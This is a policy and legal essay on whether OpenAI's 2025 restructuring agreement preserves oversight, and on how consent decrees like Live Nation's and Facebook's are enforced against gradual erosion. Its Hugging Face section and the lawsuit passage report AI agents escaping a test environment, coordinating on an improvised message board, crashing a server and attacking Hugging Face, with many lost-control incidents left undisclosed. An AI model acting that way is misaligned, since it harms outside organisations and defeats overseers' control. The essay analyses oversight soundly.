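The fullest public review of OpenAI's agreement came out in September 2026. Five people from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, two advocacy groups, wrote it for Not For Private Gain (2026), using public information. They had opposed the restructuring, but they gave credit where they found evidence. Their table rates 20 commitments:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
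|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The headquarters are still in California, and the Charter is still on the website |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, yearly training for directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule for safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit, an independent majority on the PBC's board |
| Partial, uncertain or not yet due | 4 | Protection of teenagers, board committees, a second separate director, a yearly public report |

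The review could therefore confirm only a quarter of the commitments. Most of the presumed ones concern events inside OpenAI that outsiders can't see. California's attorney general could settle at least two of them from the office's files: whether the meetings took place, and whether the committee's contract gives it an approval right. Publishing a one-page list each year would take the office very little work.

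The evidence for the three poor ratings is uneven. The rating on resources is the best supported, because the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The rating on independence was poor because six of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. But the agreement lets the PBC's board decide who is independent, so OpenAI may well have complied with the text. The rating on the mission-only rule is the weakest, because it relies mainly on safety incidents, which don't show that directors put profit first.

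After the review, the OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Paul Christiano, the former trustee of Anthropic's trust, had joined its board as the second separate director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, criticizes the appointment for coming just six weeks before the deadline, but the appointment still counts as meeting it.

The yearly report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission is harder to grade. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the critics expected the first report around the anniversary. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no such report between 7 October and 9 November 2026, but OpenAI could have published it elsewhere, so a reviewer should ask before recording a breach. A reviewer might learn little even from a punctual report because, as Claims Journal (2026) explains, a PBC's board decides which benefits and harms to report.

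California's attorney general announced an investigation in September and sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, the public was not told about roughly two-thirds of the incidents. The memorandum's regular meetings should have given the attorney general "timely information", and it is now harder to presume that they did.

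On the same scale, a fair count in early December would be six compliant, seven presumed, four doubtful and three still open. The main differences are Christiano's appointment and the doubt about the meetings.

Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, reports that by September OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety. The delay gives the attorneys general time to finish a proper review before OpenAI changes its share classes.

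### Counting the changes since October 2025

A list of commitments shows whether OpenAI has kept its promises, but checking whether the overseer has become weaker requires a comparison with the baseline. OpenAI and the attorneys general never signed a full baseline, so this table reconstructs a few entries.

| Entry | October 2025 | Latest known position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to appoint the PBC's directors | Foundation only | Unchanged | None |
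| Foundation's stake in the PBC | 26% | About 22.3%, if investors in March 2026 bought only new shares | Weaker vote, more money |
| Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | 1 of 8 | 2 of 11 | Slightly stronger |
| Nonprofit staff dedicated to oversight | None known | None known | None |
| Specialist safety teams inside OpenAI | Mission Alignment and Preparedness both exist | OpenAI has closed both | Weaker |

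The Foundation's stake shows why the third part of the review matters. In March 2026, investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. No document protecting the Foundation changed, and its shares became more valuable. But removing some of the PBC's directors without the Foundation's agreement now took about 86% of the other shares, down from about 90%. This loss of protection is small, but a few more funding rounds would add to it, and nobody would have to report the total.

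The starting date also matters when counting closed safety teams. *OpenAI Report Card* says in its summary that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the closures it describes took place over about two years. Two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before there was an agreement to measure changes against.

### What the safety committee has done

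The best evidence that OpenAI's safety committee uses its powers is testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested" two delays and had delayed other models by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

That is real oversight, and more than many critics expected. But Kolter gave no dates or reasons. The committee has existed since May 2024, so both delays could have happened before the agreement. It is also unclear from the word "requested" whether the company could have refused. A reviewer could probably settle both points in an afternoon by reading the committee's minutes.

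The committee's staffing is more worrying. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works for them full time. As of September the nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his remarks may mean less than they seem to. The PBC might lend the committee people under a services agreement that OpenAI has not published, but the committee would then depend on the company it oversees for nearly everything it knows.

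### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee's authority covers safety practices in developing models as well as releasing them, so it probably covered the decisions made before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a reviewer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start exchanging messages on an improvised board | Who noticed, and whom they told |
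| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping it "was not required" | Whether any rule sent such decisions to the committee |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI patches it and resumes testing | Whether anyone asked the committee first |
| Between 7 and 16 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face for two and a half days | Why the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running |
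| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | When the committee first heard |

The incident shows that OpenAI's staff saw several warnings and carried on testing, and that a power to halt releases offers little protection against damage that happens before a release. It doesn't show that the committee failed, because nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If it didn't know, it needs better information. If it knew and let the tests continue, the problem is its judgement, which more information would not fix.

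OpenAI says that the committee is overseeing its investigation and that the incident did not affect its customer data or services. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general.

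The comparison with other labs has some force, because models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain replies that those cases began with badly configured tests, whereas OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws and worked together. OpenAI claims to have cooperated, but the California Attorney General accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

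Ten weeks passed between the first messages and OpenAI's announcement, so a yearly review would have come too late. An agreement should also require a review within 30 days of a serious incident, a new safety policy or a large share issue.

### Two safety policies at one company

Someone who compared successive versions of OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, would find nothing to report after April 2025, because as of September 2026 OpenAI had not revised it. But in May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain lists what the second document leaves out:

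| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | They evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models that OpenAI uses only internally | Covered | Mostly not covered |

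This is a clear case of layering, where new rules are added to old ones and change how the old ones work. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote the newer document for that law, so the stricter promises in the older one now look more voluntary.

The newer document is wider in one respect, because it has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the older framework's stopping rule doesn't cover. A company can also reasonably leave a promise out of a legal document if it isn't sure it can always keep it. But this means a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also encourages them to promise less.

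OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The older framework was supposed to set out safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but it had not. OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs in August, said it would update the framework, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework did slow the company down, but OpenAI was writing the safeguards when it already needed them.

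Outsiders can still check a company's conduct against its published promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. OpenAI disputed a similar claim from a watchdog in February.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

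Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities.

| Version | Main change | Against the previous version | Against 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Links capability thresholds to required safeguards, and lengthens the gap between full tests from three months to six | Clearer, but with less frequent testing | Mixed |
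| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons and splits the one for AI research | More detailed | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for the next class of models no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker on security | Weaker on security and testing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of competitors, and adds regular risk reports and a safety roadmap | Weaker on stopping, stronger on disclosure | Central promise gone |

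Anthropic gave several reasons for the 2026 change. It said that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It had also found that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder than expected. Governments had been slow to act, and no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

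Anthropic learned after 2023 that thresholds are difficult to measure, and this justifies rewriting them. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for change, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. Anthropic also still believes that the danger exists. Under the test for telling adaptation from erosion, the answer then depends on whether someone can still stop a dangerous model. The directors can, but they no longer have a rule specifying when they must.

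Anthropic's overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had little say in this change. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but not to get its consent. The change also came two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board.

### What the law requires when a policy changes

SB 53 has applied to the largest AI developers since January 2026. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

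The EU's code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first US company to sign. Under the code, each update to a company's framework should come with a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed. The company must send the full updated text to the EU's AI Office within five business days. At least every 12 months, it must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company is following it.

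The EU's rules are more useful to an annual reviewer because they cover every update and require checks on what a company does as well as what its documents say. They are less useful to the public because a company may publish only a summary. SB 53 makes the changes public but lets the developer decide, at least at first, which ones are material. Federal rules may also override SB 53, since OpenAI supports rules that would do this to state laws on frontier AI safety. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53.

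Neither set of rules requires a company to publish the total change. Suppose a framework promises outside testers 30 days with each model, and the company cuts this by five days a year for four years. The last notice would accurately report a cut from 15 days to 10, but only a reader who had kept all four notices would know that the testers had lost two-thirds of their original time.

Even adding up the notices works only if they mention every change, and by Zhu's count, Anthropic's explanation of its third version left some out. The notices may also cover the wrong document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so the law's 30-day rule may not have applied to the policy that contained the promise to pause.

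A cumulative changelog would fix most of this. For each commitment, the company would list the original wording, the current wording, and every document that has contained the commitment, whether or not the law required that document. The company would have to choose which version to treat as the original. Some early promises were badly written, so it should be able to give its reasons beside each change. Compiling the first changelog might take a few weeks, but each later revision would add only a few lines.

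## Enforcing the agreement when no single step is a breach

An annual review may show that an overseer has lost much of its power, but it can't make the firm restore any of it. If the firm refuses, the overseer has to persuade a judge, who will want to know which term the firm broke and when. After a gradual loss, the overseer may have no good answer, because its best evidence is the combined effect of many changes, while the law of enforcement mostly deals with single acts.

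### The four corners of a decree

The bus company Greyhound bought a majority of Armour, one of the five meatpackers bound by the 1920 decree. Greyhound also owned two catering and restaurant businesses with combined sales of more than $110 million in 1968. The decree barred Armour from dealing in a long list of foods and from owning any interest in a company that did, but it did not mention such a company owning Armour.

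In *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), the government argued that the purchase defeated the decree's purpose, which was to keep meatpackers out of the retail food business. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a court must find the scope of a consent decree "within its four corners". He reasoned that both sides give up a trial in return for precise terms, so the decree has no purpose of its own and reflects only as much of each side's aims as that side had the bargaining power to get. He also noted that one paragraph of the decree bound the companies' "successors and assigns", while the paragraph on their controlling stockholders did not.

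After the ruling, the government could still ask the court to modify the decree or bring a new case under merger law. Either way, it would have to prove that the purchase was dangerous, even though a decree is supposed to save the overseer from proving the danger again each time.

Four years later, the Supreme Court softened the rule a little in a case about ITT Continental Baking. Judges may consider the circumstances in which the parties signed, any technical meaning their words had, and documents that the decree expressly incorporates. A signed baseline attached to the agreement would therefore be within its four corners, but one that the overseer only kept on file might not be.

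### Proving contempt

A federal court generally needs clear and convincing evidence that a firm disobeyed a clear order to hold it in civil contempt. Most civil claims only have to be more likely true than not, which is called the preponderance of the evidence standard.

The stricter standard disadvantages an overseer that has moderately strong evidence of many breaches. Suppose the overseer alleges six breaches, the evidence makes each one 60% likely, and "clear and convincing" means about 75%, though courts don't fix a number. The overseer loses all six claims. But if the incidents are independent, the chance that the firm committed at least one breach is more than 99%.

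Lowering the standard to a preponderance of the evidence also has a drawback. The overseer would win all six claims, although on average two or three of the alleged breaches never happened. A firm can reasonably object to paying a large fine when the evidence is that uncertain, but it has less reason to object if the court only orders it to restore what the overseer has lost.

### Lapses that the overseer let pass

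Even a clear breach can become hard to enforce if the overseer has tolerated it. Suppose an agreement requires a report every quarter, and for three years the firm sends one every six months. The firm has three possible defences:

- **Waiver:** the overseer knew about its right and chose to give it up.
- **Estoppel:** the overseer led the firm to believe that it would not insist, and the firm relied on this to its cost, for example by disbanding the team that wrote the reports.
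- **Course of performance:** the parties' behaviour shows what they understood an unclear term to mean. This works better if the agreement says "regular" reports than if it says "quarterly".

Drafters usually respond with a non-waiver clause, which states that the overseer does not lose a right by failing to use it. American courts often hold that conduct can waive even this clause. The Texas Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Shields v. Bradberry* (2017), where a landlord had repeatedly accepted late rent and the tenant argued that the lease no longer required punctual payment. The court ruled for the landlord, holding that a party can waive a non-waiver clause, but not merely through conduct that the clause says is not a waiver.

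A non-waiver clause also does little to stop a court from using course of performance, meaning how the parties have acted under the agreement, as evidence of what its terms mean, because that use doesn't depend on anyone having given up a right. Public overseers have some extra protection that private trusts and committees lack, because courts seldom apply estoppel against the government. Both kinds of overseer should answer each lapse with a short letter, naming the term and stating that it still applies.

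### Who can sue for a charity

The beneficiaries of a charity are usually the public. If any member of the public could sue, charities would spend much of their money on lawyers, so the law leaves most enforcement to the state. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI refers to the office's "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts.

In California, a charity's directors and officers can also sue over a breach of charitable trust. So can a private person to whom the attorney general grants "relator" status, which lets that person bring the case under the state's supervision. Donors generally can't sue unless they reserved the right to. Relator status could help when the attorney general has a good case but no budget for it, but not when the attorney general doesn't want the case brought.

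### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Live Nation was the largest concert promoter in the United States when it agreed in 2009 to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest seller of tickets for major concert venues. The government feared that the merged company would use its concerts to make venues buy its ticketing services. In July 2010 a court approved a ten-year consent decree that allowed the merger. The company had to license its ticketing software to a rival, AEG, and sell a smaller ticketing business. It could not retaliate against a venue for using another ticket seller, or provide concerts only on the condition that the venue used Ticketmaster.

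The original judgment, published by the Justice Department, also let the company bundle its services "in any combination" and use its own business judgment, as long as it respected those bans. Evidence that a venue had lost concerts did not by itself prove a violation, or even create a presumption of one. This rule protected honest decisions about where a band should play, but it also meant that a venue whose concerts dwindled had to find out why before it could prove a violation.

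The Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (January 2020) alleged that Live Nation had violated the judgment between 2012 and March 2019. It described six venues without naming them. Live Nation denied the allegations, and the parties settled before a court ruled on them. The last column of this table applies to each dispute the penalties that Live Nation accepted for future violations, assuming that the dispute fell within one ticketing contract.

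| Venue | Alleged conduct | Penalty under the 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | A promoter threatens to withhold concerts. Live Nation had expected to bring three or four a year and brings none in the next year | $2 million |
| B | An executive says the venue "won't see any Live Nation shows". Weekly booking talks stop until it returns to Ticketmaster | $2 million |
| C | Ticketmaster's president threatens a "nuclear" response | $1 million |
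| D | An executive twice warns that concerts are at risk, and the venue renews with Ticketmaster | $1 million |
| E | Executives make repeated threats, and Live Nation's concerts there fall by almost half on average | $2 million |
| F | Concerts fall for two years after the venue changes ticket seller | $1 million |

These were alleged breaches, so the case is not pure erosion, but their effect was gradual. According to the department, venues across the country came to expect punishment for leaving Ticketmaster, so many stayed without anyone threatening them. If a venue renews its contract out of fear alone, there is no breach for a court to punish.

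The company had also argued for narrow readings of the decree. For example, it disputed that a ban on withholding "live entertainment events" covered the concerts themselves as well as the services needed to stage them.

### What the 2020 amendment changed

The Justice Department's *[Proposed] Amended Final Judgment* (2020) addressed each of these arguments. It specified that withholding a single concert could be a violation, and Live Nation gave up any argument that the government had to identify particular missing shows. Lost concerts alone were still not enough to prove a violation.

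In two other terms, the parties agreed to depart from the usual rules of enforcement. The government and the states could now prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence. The court was also to interpret the decree so as to restore competition, so they no longer had to rely on a purely literal reading. It could hold the company in contempt for breaking any specific and reasonably detailed term "whether or not it is clear and unambiguous on its face". Under *Armour*, a decree has no purpose of its own, but the parties can write one into it.

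An independent monitor, chosen by the department and paid by Live Nation, got access to the company's staff and records. Live Nation had to tell every venue about the decree at the start of ticketing negotiations and release the venue from any duty to report its contacts with the government. This was a sensible way to find evidence, since the people who knew about threats had the most to fear from reporting them. The main terms now ran until 31 December 2025, and for four years after that any plaintiff could still sue over earlier violations. Live Nation also paid $3 million towards the government's costs.

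The penalties were the weakest part. The company would pay $1 million for making threats and another $1 million for retaliating, no matter how many times it did either during one venue's contract. All six disputes in the table would have cost Live Nation about $9 million, less than 0.1% of its 2019 revenue. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, wrote in a letter published in TicketNews' *Antitrust Institute Slams DOJ Missed Opportunity in Live Nation Settlement* (2020) that changing the conduct terms "does little or nothing to deter" the company.

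### From the decree to a new lawsuit

In May 2024 the department and a group of states sued to break up the company, without relying on the decree. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Sues to Break Up Live Nation, Ticketmaster ‘Monopoly’*, they said in the complaint that the decree had addressed a different claim and had "failed to restrain" the companies from breaking other antitrust laws.

The new case let the plaintiffs challenge together practices that the decree had treated separately. JD Supra's *DOJ Seeks an Encore Showdown with Live Nation and Ticketmaster* explains that the complaint described separate practices as working together to sustain one monopoly. General antitrust law allows a court to judge a whole pattern of behaviour, but the plaintiffs must then prove the monopoly and the harm, which takes years.

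In March 2026, one week into the trial, the federal government settled on terms that leave Ticketmaster with Live Nation. Six states joined the settlement, while 33 others and the District of Columbia continued the case, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* (2026). On 15 April the jury found for the remaining plaintiffs on every claim, including that fans had paid $1.72 too much per ticket.

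The federal deal would extend the decree by eight years. MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026) says Live Nation would also give up 13 exclusive booking agreements with amphitheatres, and Ticketmaster would have to offer major venues a non-exclusive contract as well as an exclusive one. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports the department's argument that this would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win. AEG (2026) told the department that it had seen the limits of conduct terms under both earlier versions of the decree, and how hard it was to detect violations. AEG competes with Live Nation, so it would gain from a break-up, but the department's own 2020 filing supports AEG's account of the earlier decree.

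According to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, Judge Arun Subramanian had not decided as of 24 November 2026 whether the settlement was in the public interest. He also had not ruled on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict. If the verdict stands, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028. A break-up would then come about sixteen years after the first alleged violation.

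The department is probably right that its settlement would take effect sooner. But the 2020 amendment was also quick, and four years later the department said the decree had failed. An eight-year extension would need much higher penalties, or a presumption of retaliation when a venue's concerts fall sharply after it changes ticket seller.

The states could continue their case because they were plaintiffs in their own right. If the federal government had been the only plaintiff, its settlement would have ended the trial after a week.

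### The Facebook orders

The FTC has tried much larger penalties. Its 2012 order barred Facebook, now Meta, from misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy, and required an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data taken from its users through a quiz app. The scale of the data collection became public only in March 2018.

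In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, to settle charges that it had broken the order. A new twenty-year order created a privacy committee of independent directors and required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it put few limits on the data Facebook could collect.

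In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again. It alleged that Meta had broken both orders, and said the independent assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. The proposal would bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme met the order's requirements. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya supported starting the process but doubted whether the rule on minors was connected closely enough to the alleged violations. Meta asked the court that had approved the 2019 settlement to intervene, but the court refused in November 2023. In spring 2024 the two sides were still litigating whether the FTC could reopen the order.

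The FTC had an advantage over the Justice Department because it could propose new terms for its own order without first winning a contempt case. That power is valuable to an overseer facing gradual change, but Bedoya's doubt suggests that the new terms must address the violation, not whatever else now worries the overseer. The $5 billion penalty in 2019 doesn't seem to have settled much. If the FTC's later allegations are right, it was not enough to secure compliance, and if they are wrong, the firm still faced demands for stricter terms after paying it.

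### Do conduct promises work?

The Live Nation and Facebook cases are famous because things went wrong, so they can't show how often conduct promises fail. Studies of merger remedies cover a broader range of cases and usually compare conduct promises with structural remedies, in which a company sells or separates part of its business.

The FTC's staff published a study in January 2017 of 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012. They examined 50 of these through interviews with buyers, competitors and customers. A remedy succeeded if competition stayed at its level before the merger, or returned to it within two or three years. By this measure:

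| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| All 50 orders | More than 80% maintained or restored competition |
| Sale of a complete, running business | All succeeded |
| Sale of selected assets | About 70% succeeded |
| Orders on vertical mergers, between firms at different stages of supply | All four succeeded |

The last row offers only weak support for conduct promises, which are most common in vertical mergers, because it covers just four cases. If three in ten such remedies failed, four successes in a row would still happen about a quarter of the time. The staff were also judging their own agency's work, and because the definition of success was based on two or three years, a promise that wore away in year eight could still count as a success.

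John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, was much less optimistic in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015). He combined published studies of about 40 mergers and measured success by changes in prices. Prices usually rose, even where the authorities had imposed remedies, and they rose more after conduct remedies than after sales of businesses.

Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that Kwoka's sample was small and came from a few industries, and that he had not properly allowed for some studies being more precise than others. Kwoka defended his results in print. The criticism applies most strongly to his findings on remedies, because only some of the mergers had any, and dividing those by type leaves very small groups. Authorities may also choose conduct remedies for different kinds of merger than they do other remedies, in which case the conduct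 remedies might not have caused the larger price rises.

Kwoka's theoretical argument is more persuasive than his averages. In 2012, he and Diana Moss of the American Antitrust Institute argued that a conduct remedy requires a firm to act against its own interests while its overseers know much less than it does. Both problems apply to an agreement that requires an AI company to delay a profitable model. A safety committee can't be sold to a competitor as a business unit can, so the nearest structural remedy is to give it its own staff, money and computing. The studies don't test that arrangement, but it at least reduces what the overseer has to police.

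### Remedies for a gradual loss

Several remedies would make gradual losses easier to enforce against. Some are already common, while others exist only in different fields.

| Remedy | What it adds | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower standard of proof | The overseer can win with moderately strong evidence | Yes. By January 2020 the Justice Department had it in seven other recent proposed decrees as well as Live Nation's |
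| Reading by purpose | The firm can't rely on a gap in the wording | Yes, in the same decrees |
| Extension after a violation | The firm gains less by waiting for the end date | Yes, automatically in FTC orders. Live Nation's overseers have to ask the court |
| Recovery of costs | The overseer can afford a long case | Yes. Live Nation paid $3 million |
| Burden on the firm to show that the total change is harmless | The overseer only has to prove the total | A proposal for oversight agreements, though merger law has a similar presumption |
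| Restoration of earlier rights on a trigger | The overseer regains what it lost without first proving fault | Yes, in company finance, but as a general remedy for erosion it is a proposal |

Under US merger law, courts presume that a deal is harmful if it greatly increases concentration in a market, and the companies then have to produce evidence against the presumption. An oversight agreement could create the same presumption once the overseer proves that an entry in the baseline has fallen by an agreed amount. The firm can explain the change better than the overseer can because it made the change and has the records. Presuming harm from a reduction of any size would be unfair, since some entries will fall for innocent reasons every year.

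Preferred shares are the best model for restoration. They pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote on directors. The New York Stock Exchange expects a listed company to let preferred shareholders elect at least two directors once it has missed dividends equal to six quarterly payments. The missed payments do not have to be consecutive, and nobody has to prove that the company meant harm.

Restoration works best for things the firm can give back quickly, such as testing time, access to records or a budget. The firm can't recall a model whose weights are public, or bring back an expert who has joined another company. The trigger for restoration also has to be something both sides can count, because otherwise they will go to court over whether it has occurred.

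### Taking OpenAI's agreement to court

Suppose that by 2029 OpenAI's safety committee has half the testing time it had in October 2025, fewer people to help it, and no say over several new kinds of product. Suppose also that OpenAI mentioned most of these changes at its quarterly meetings with California's attorney general, who did not object. A dispute over the changes would go to the San Francisco Superior Court under paragraph 24 of the memorandum.

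The attorney general should bring one claim about the combined effect of the changes rather than a separate claim about each one. Paragraph 9 promises the committee an "effective approval right" consistent with practice before the restructuring, and many small losses can make a right ineffective. California courts interpret a contract by what the parties jointly intended, and they admit outside evidence of a meaning that the wording can reasonably have. These rules are more favourable than *Armour*. But without a signed baseline, the attorney general would have to prove what the practice was in 2025.

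Because the memorandum is a contract and not a court order, the attorney general needs only a preponderance of the evidence to prove a breach, but OpenAI can't be in contempt until it disobeys a judge's order. The memorandum sets no penalties, appoints no monitor and has no rule for restoring lost powers. It covers the cost of reviewing certain transactions, but not the cost of a lawsuit.

OpenAI would point to the attorney general's silence. In paragraph 28, the office "reserves all rights and waives none", which helps. But that paragraph is about relying on OpenAI's information before the deal, so a judge might not apply it to three years of quarterly meetings. A letter after each meeting would be much safer.

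The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that is a party to the memorandum. A judge could order it to use its control over the PBC, but the PBC could argue that it made no promise to the state. The memorandum also has no clause binding successors, the same omission that hurt the government in *Armour*.

The attorney general has one drastic option, which is to try to reopen the restructuring itself. Paragraph 22 made the state's decision not to object conditional on complete information and no material change in OpenAI's business, so the state could try this if OpenAI withheld something important in 2025. But investors have bought many new shares since then, and a judge would be very reluctant to undo their purchases. Because nobody expects the state to carry out this threat, it does little to protect a committee's testing time.

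The state can also use general law, as the plaintiffs did against Live Nation. California's lawsuit of November 2026 asks for civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide for. Such a case may punish OpenAI for past harm, but it is less suited to restoring the committee's powers before anything goes wrong.

An amendment could fill most of these gaps:

> (1) The court will read this agreement in light of the danger described in the Schedule, and will consider all changes since October 2025 together. (2) If the Attorney General shows by a preponderance of the evidence that any item in the Schedule has fallen by 20%, OpenAI must show that the changes together have not made the committee less able to detect or stop a dangerous model. (3) The item returns to its original level 30 days after the Attorney General gives notice of such a fall, unless a judge suspends the notice. (4) If the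 Attorney General proves a breach, the PBC pays the reasonable costs of the investigation and the lawsuit. (5) Silence or delay is never consent. Only a signed and published waiver that names a term and an end date can relax that term. (6) The PBC and its successors are parties to this agreement.

In the example, the lost testing time would be restored within 30 days, and OpenAI would have to explain the rest. An automatic extension would add nothing, because the memorandum has no end date.

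OpenAI would object most to paragraph 3, which lets an elected official delay its models before a judge has ruled. A hostile attorney general could use these notices to pressure the company over something unrelated. The court's power to suspend a notice reduces this risk, provided it can hear the case within days. The paragraph also restores only what the committee had before, so after a mistaken notice OpenAI would lose some weeks to testing but would not be fined.

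None of this helps if the attorney general decides not to enforce the agreement. Delaware has its own agreement with OpenAI, so its attorney general could still act, as the states did when the federal government settled with Live Nation. Any amendment should state that a waiver or settlement by one state does not bind the other.
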